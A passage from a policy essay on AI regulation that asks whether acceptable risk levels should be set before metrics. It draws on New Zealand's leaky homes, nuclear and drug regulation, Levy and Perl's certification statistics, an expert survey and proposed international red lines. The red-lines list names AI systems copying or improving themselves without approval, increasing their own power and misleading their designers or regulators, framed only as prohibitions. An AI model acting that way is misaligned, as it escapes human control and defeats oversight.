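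Much of this concerns companies' objectives, which range from legal compliance to profit. A government can decide to prevent AI models from helping someone spread a disease before it knows how they might do so. A regulator therefore has good reason to start with a list of harms and to expect later findings to add to it. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to its framework only in 2025.

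### Easy to count, hard to replace

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how research neglects harms that are hard to measure. Testers can easily spot hostile statements about a group of people, and developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make them. But models trained this way still describe different groups in subtly different terms. A regulator who counted only hostile statements would conclude that the developers had solved the problem.

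Having a goal doesn't prevent this mistake. US nuclear regulators had a goal in words and still left sabotage out of their numerical limits because they couldn't estimate the risk. But the goal made the omission visible, because "no significant additional risk" ought to include sabotage. Without a goal, critics would have had no agreed standard for calling the numbers incomplete.

Metrics are only sometimes hard to replace. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations survived in state law after President Trump revoked the order it came from. But the EPA has twice changed which particles it measures since 1971, and the FDA dropped its limits for diabetes drugs after eleven years. In both cases the agency could defend the change by pointing to an unchanged goal, such as protecting public health.

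Goals can be even harder to replace than metrics. The Delaney Clause still forces the FDA to ban food additives that the agency considers harmless to people, almost 70 years after Congress passed it. A regulator who worries about getting stuck with a bad metric should therefore worry about a bad goal too. A broad goal carries less of this risk because it leaves room for new evidence, whereas the Delaney Clause fixed both the harm and the permitted amount, which was zero.

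### When the goal is to learn more

Casper and colleagues propose a different starting point: "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence". They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these can supply the missing knowledge.

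Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these requires the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. They argue that the evidence won't appear by itself, because companies have reason not to write down the dangers they find. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a design fault may help the other side win a lawsuit. A government that waits for evidence before it regulates could therefore wait a long time.

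A reporting rule still has a goal when a metric determines who must report. Casper and colleagues defend compute and cost thresholds for deciding which models developers must register, since a false alarm only means some paperwork for the company. The goal of such a rule concerns what the regulator knows rather than how many people suffer harm.

Even a regulator that only wants to learn needs a rough list of harms. Casper and colleagues describe all 15 measures as "risk-agnostic", which is true of a register but less true of incident reports. They want developers to report "substantial" incidents, and someone has to decide what is substantial. If the regulator counts only deaths and injuries, developers won't have to report that a model helped criminals empty a million bank accounts.

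A goal of learning more also has no natural end. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry used calls for further research to delay regulation, and a law aimed only at collecting evidence could delay it in the same way. To avoid this, the law could set a date by which the regulator must either propose limits or explain why the evidence doesn't justify them.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

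New Zealand's building reforms show what can go wrong when a regulator has a clear goal but no good way to check whether it has been met. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed building rules with a national code that described what buildings had to achieve. Roofs and outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. The government published some approved designs, but builders could use any other design if they convinced the local council or a private certifier that it would work.

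Builders began building many Mediterranean-style houses with flat roofs, little or no overhang, and walls covered in plaster or fibre-cement sheets. Rain got in around windows, balconies and joints, and many of the walls had no drained gap to let it out. In the second half of the 1990s, New Zealand also began to allow house frames made of untreated pine, which rots quickly if it stays wet. Councils and certifiers approved the walls without a standard test of whether they kept water out. The damage was inside the walls, so owners often noticed it only years later.

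An official inquiry led by Don Hunn in 2002 found failures throughout the building system. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home. Many of the builders and certifiers had gone out of business by then, so much of the cost fell on owners and councils.

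The goal was sound and the government kept it, but the way people checked designs changed. New guidance gave each design points for features such as height, narrow eaves and exposure to wind, and the total helped determine which walls needed a drained gap behind the cladding. A design that scored more than 20 fell outside the approved solutions. New Zealand thus added a metric and thresholds more than ten years after setting the goal, and after thousands of families had bought rotting houses.

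Broad goals were only partly to blame in this case, because the decision to allow untreated timber relaxed a specific rule. Treated timber would have rotted more slowly, even in leaking walls. The case still reveals a gap in the argument for setting the goal before the metric, which doesn't establish how long a regulator can safely wait before adding the metric. IMO's system avoids this problem by requiring verification before shipbuilders rely on the detailed rules.

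### From principles to rules

The principles-first approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI would involve much closer supervision than New Zealand's builders had. A developer might have to reduce risks "to an acceptable level" and submit a safety case before releasing a model. Outside experts would test the model, and some officials might work permanently in the developer's offices. The regulator would need the power to correct practices that violate the principles. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as what information developers must report.

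A principle could turn into a rule in stages. Suppose a regulator first requires developers to prevent their models from giving substantial help with cyberattacks. After reviewing 20 safety cases, it finds that outside testers regularly discover weaknesses that developers' own staff missed, so it requires outside testing for every new model. Once several teams can reproduce each other's results, it sets a pass mark. Each step makes the original principle more precise, and the regulator can explain where the pass mark came from.

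Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their approach. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are in the best position to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, yet they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The few large companies involved can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

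The claim about judging is the most doubtful. New Zealand's councils found it very hard to judge unfamiliar walls, and walls are much simpler than AI models. Schuett and colleagues respond that regulators can consult independent experts and should urgently build their own expertise. Hiring staff is therefore part of the sequence. If a government adopts the principles years before it has people who can read a safety case critically, companies will in effect decide what the principles mean.

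US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues wrote that the regulator's own experts began with concrete rules and later modified them under a more principles-based approach. They thought this order could suit AI if officials could write down effective safety measures that already existed, if outsiders could improve those measures about as well as the companies could, and if legal certainty were a priority. They didn't think these conditions held for most frontier AI requirements, but thought officials could already write specific rules for some.

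The form of the law affects how easily principles can become rules. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended that a first British law on frontier AI should build up regulators' expertise and the science of evaluating risks. It also recommended that Parliament leave most technical details, including thresholds and evaluation metrics, to expert bodies that could update them more easily. But a threshold may also determine how many people a product is allowed to harm, and if Parliament treats the threshold as a technical detail, it leaves that decision to the experts too.

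## Does the acceptable level have to be fixed before risk can be measured?

Parliament could keep that decision for itself by fixing the acceptable level of harm before any expert designs a test. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. How much risk is acceptable is a value judgement, so no measurement can settle it.
2. People who choose the level after seeing a product's results will tend to choose one that the product meets.
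3. A test needs a pass mark, because otherwise nobody can pass or fail it.
4. An authority should therefore fix the acceptable level before anyone measures the risk.

The first premise is right, but people can make a value judgement before or after seeing the facts. The third is wrong because measuring a risk is different from judging whether it is acceptable. An airline can weigh a suitcase before setting a baggage limit, and needs the limit only to decide whether to refuse the suitcase.

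The second premise is the important one, because a regulator that has already seen the best app's error rate can easily declare it tolerable. Koessler and colleagues expect AI companies to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder.

But the regulator only has to set the limit before it sees the results for the product under review. It can already know how earlier apps and human nurses perform. Sometimes it needs a baseline like this. Koessler and colleagues note that where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, somebody must estimate that danger before setting a limit on how much AI may add to it.

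### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl turn the argument into a certification procedure. In the first stage, a public authority fixes δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variation the system must handle. They compare setting δ to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting the accidents that still happen below it. In the second stage, the developer tests the system from the outside and gets a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

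The example is a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake. A tool called RoMA takes one image and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin in case the sample of images understates the error rate.

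The main advantage of this procedure is that anyone can confirm or refute the certificate by repeating the test with the same δ and ε. Nobody can do that with a company's statement that its remaining risk is "acceptable".

However, the range of inputs isn't entirely fixed. When researchers changed single characters in text to imitate typing errors, the scores of large language models often didn't follow a bell curve. In such cases, Levy and Perl let developers narrow the range until the method works, as long as they flag what the certificate leaves out. The test results then help determine what the developer has to prove, and fixing the level first was meant to prevent that kind of adjustment. A symptom checker certified for synonyms but not for typing errors would be little help to someone typing on a phone while in pain.

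The certificate also covers only accidental variation, not deliberate attacks. It would therefore not address the misuse that worries many people about frontier AI.

### One in a billion, and the tests it would take

Levy and Perl's limit for the emergency brake, one failure in a billion hours, is borrowed from aviation. They present it as the product of expert deliberation and public commitment, but British regulators derived it from the accident rate of existing airliners. Even this example of a level fixed in advance therefore came after decades of measurement. Levy and Perl acknowledge that many uses of AI have no accident record to derive a level from.

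They calculate the margin for a lucky sample with Hoeffding's inequality. If someone runs n independent tests, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the measured rate by t or more is at most e<sup>−2nt²</sup>. For 99 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.01, which gives:

n ≥ ln(100) / (2t<sup>2</sup>)

The upper bound is the measured rate plus t, so t can't be larger than the limit itself. With t = 10<sup>−9</sup>:

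n ≥ 4.6 / (2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

At a million tests a second, this would take about 73,000 years, and the network would pass only if its measured failure rate were zero. Levy and Perl say that developers can work out the sample size in advance and that Hoeffding's bounds are "notoriously conservative", but they don't give the figure.

Most of the problem comes from the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for common failures as well as rare ones, so it requires far more tests than necessary when failures are rare. For the same limit and confidence, the usual formula for tests without a failure requires only 4.6 billion tests, 500 million times fewer, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

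The 77-minute estimate is still optimistic, because the developer would need billions of independent, realistic images with correct labels. It also treats a limit per hour of driving as a limit per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 1 in 100 trillion, and the 77 minutes would become 16 years.

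RoMA's bell curve may offer a way around these numbers, since it lets testers estimate the rate of failures they have never seen. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, RoMA came within 1 percent of it in under 16 minutes. But a one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and a sample of 1,000 typically contains only one or two values more than three standard deviations out. The sample therefore can't show whether the curve fits where the rare failures are. In one experiment with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a language model was robust in 93.94 percent of cases, and the true figure was 93.84 percent. That error of 0.1 percentage points is small, but it is a million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

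Levy and Perl would also divide the limit among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often the car meets it. If glare affects 1 percent of driving hours and is allotted half the limit, the network may fail in glare 50 times in a billion. If glare affects 10 percent of hours instead, the figure falls to 5. So someone has to measure exposure to each condition before engineers can use the authority's number as a requirement.

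An authority should therefore find out what testers can verify before it announces a level. Verifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2.3 million tests, even with Hoeffding's inequality. If pedestrians need more protection than any test can demonstrate, the authority shouldn't settle for a weaker limit because it is easier to check. It can demand other safeguards, such as a separate radar that also triggers the brake, or refuse approval.

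### Do people accept levels of risk at all?

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) make a more basic objection in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argue that what people find acceptable depends on the options they have to choose between, so no "single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk for a whole society.

Suppose a symptom-checking app causes ten deaths per million consultations. People on an island without a doctor may accept it, because otherwise they would have to guess. In a city with a free all-night clinic, the same app would be a poor choice. If a clinic opened on the island, the app might become unacceptable there too, although its risk hadn't changed.

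Whoever lists the options therefore has a lot of influence. The National Academies give the example of 1970s analysts who compared nuclear power with coal but didn't consider slowing the growth in energy demand. A reactor that looks acceptable next to a coal plant may look much less acceptable next to better insulation.

Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, applies similar reasoning to very small risks. He argues that regulators should consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone exposed, rather than dismiss a risk for its size alone, as they sometimes do. A patient could reasonably object to a one in a million risk of death from a feature that only makes an app look nicer.

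Fischhoff and colleagues also doubt that anyone can separate facts from values as cleanly as Levy and Perl's two stages require. They agree that trying to do so makes debates clearer. But people's values influence which facts they look for, and people may not have settled preferences about an unfamiliar danger. Someone might reject an app that "kills one patient per million consultations" and accept one that "is free of fatal errors 99.9999 percent of the time". If an authority asks the public to choose δ, the answer may therefore depend on how the question is worded.

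These arguments are strong against a single limit for all AI systems, but weaker against a limit for one use in one setting, where most people have similar alternatives. A regulator can also allow more risk for products with greater benefits. The victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital never chose between options, and a limit may protect them when other people's choices don't. Fischhoff and colleagues themselves want legislation to give agencies "clear, feasible, predictable mandates", which would be difficult if agencies had to make every decision from scratch.

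### Uncertain estimates and convenient ones

Even a sensible limit is hard to apply while estimates of AI risk are so uncertain. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of a serious attack per year. If the best estimate for a new model is 0.6 percent, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 5 percent, a regulator can't be sure whether the model complies.

The regulator then needs a rule for uncertain cases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* mentions comparing the limit with either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval. The model in the example passes under the first rule and fails under the second. When the interval overlaps the limit, the paper recommends a larger study. A larger study works for human uplift tests, because more participants narrow the interval, but asking more experts may not help if they all lack the same data.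 Choosing between the two rules is then part of deciding how much risk to accept.

The same paper argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It would set them where the increase in risk is "substantial" but not yet severe, and it defines substantial as "something greater than detectable". That definition makes the threshold depend on the size of the study. An uplift study with 20 people in each group can reliably detect a difference in success rates of about 40 percentage points, while one with 2,000 in each group can detect a difference of about 4. The regulator would have to choose a study size before the threshold had a definite value.

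A further objection to fixed limits is that they give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. If a risk model has five steps and an analyst lowers the probability of each by a fifth, the final estimate falls by about two thirds, although each change may look reasonable. Without a limit, the company could keep the higher estimate and call it acceptable. The company can influence the outcome either way, but an outside assessor can check an estimate against evidence, whereas no evidence can refute an opinion about what is acceptable. A fixed limit therefore makes the company's conclusion easier to challenge, provided that somebody checks the estimate.

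Because risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues propose that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. If a model exceeded the threshold, the company might have to pay for further tests by outsiders, or tell its board or the regulator, either of which could have a veto. As estimates improved, the threshold would have more influence on decisions. This seems right while the estimates are so weak, provided that somebody has a veto or the company must publish its reasons for going ahead.

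### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about many of these points in September and October 2024 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's expert network, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Average rating |
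|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes it hard to set and apply risk thresholds | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deploying a system | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Because estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

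The experts distrusted the estimates but still wanted to use them. The last statement was worded against strict rules, so the average of zero means the group neither supported nor opposed such rules overall. That average could reflect indifference or two opposing camps that cancel each other out. Doubt about estimates can lead one person to oppose a strict rule as arbitrary and another to support it as a necessary precaution.

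Survey participants gave only mild support to basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, as when a risk tolerance is converted into a test score. Private-sector participants were slightly against it on average (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). Only about 25 of the 116 people who completed the survey were from the private sector, but the confidence interval for the difference between the groups (0.36 to 1.20) excludes zero.

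One possible explanation is self-interest, since a risk threshold would let outsiders argue that a company's capability threshold is too lax. Another is that people in companies know better how unreliable the measurements are. But the private group agreed less than the others that the limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 compared with 1.46). This counts against the second explanation, although evaluating a model's abilities is not the same as estimating risk.

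Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also didn't ask whether the acceptable level should be set before the metric, so the ratings show which uses of thresholds experts would support, but not which order works best.

### Provisional numbers and red lines

Legislators who can't agree on an acceptable level of risk may still agree on a numerical threshold. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people often agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, some people want to protect endangered species for the animals' sake and others because the species may be useful to humans, but both groups can vote for the same law.

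A compute threshold can win support in the same way. One legislator may want it because large models could help terrorists, and another because he thinks the biggest companies should have to report what they are doing. Neither has to say how many deaths would be acceptable. Officials can apply the threshold today, and the resulting reports may later help someone set an acceptable level.

The disagreement returns when the threshold needs revising. Suppose better training methods let ordinary companies build models as capable as last year's largest with a tenth of the compute. The first legislator will want to lower the threshold, because smaller models have become dangerous. The second may want to keep it, because it was never meant to cover ordinary companies. They never agreed on a reason for the threshold, so they have no shared way to decide whether to change it, and it is likely to stay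 the same.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere, suggests dynamic thresholds instead of static ones. A law could, for example, cover the ten largest training runs of the past year. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the law would cover ten models regardless of how many models were dangerous.

Red lines are another way to act before anyone can estimate the risk, because they don't require a probability. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. No AI system should:

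- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

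The experts in the survey supported pausing development and deployment when a model crosses a red line (1.27). They gave less support to a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards (0.83).

Four of the five proposed lines depend on a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". Before an inspector can enforce the line on cyberattacks, somebody has to decide whether a loss of $1 million is serious. Defining these words therefore involves deciding what level is acceptable. The line on copying and improvement is the closest to a simple yes or no, but it also needs interpretation. If a manager approves a month of automated AI research in one email, it isn't obvious that they have explicitly approved each improvement.

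### What a review clause would need

The experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be updated periodically (1.47). A date for the update isn't enough by itself, as an invented clause for the symptom checker shows:

> The limit is 1 missed emergency in 1,000, because nurses on the national helpline miss about that many. Companies must report missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits every three months. By 1 March 2029, the regulator must publish a review and either confirm or change the limit. It may loosen the limit only if patients would still be at no greater risk than callers to the helpline.

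Stating the reason for the limit gives the reviewers something to check. If a better study finds that nurses miss only 1 in 2,000 emergencies, the reviewers know which way the limit should move. The reports on hospital visits may reveal a harm that the metric leaves out, as the diabetes trials revealed heart failure. The last sentence prevents the regulator from loosening the limit merely because popular apps fail the test.

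The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the review date. Letting the limit expire gives companies a reason to delay the review, but letting it continue can leave a bad limit in place for decades. A reasonable compromise is to keep the limit in force but let patients or companies ask a court to order the review.

AI changes a lot in three years, so the clause should also allow an earlier review after specific events, such as spot checks showing that models just below a compute threshold are as capable as those above it. Legislators should state this power explicitly in the law to avoid a dispute like the one over the EPA's early revision of its soot standard.
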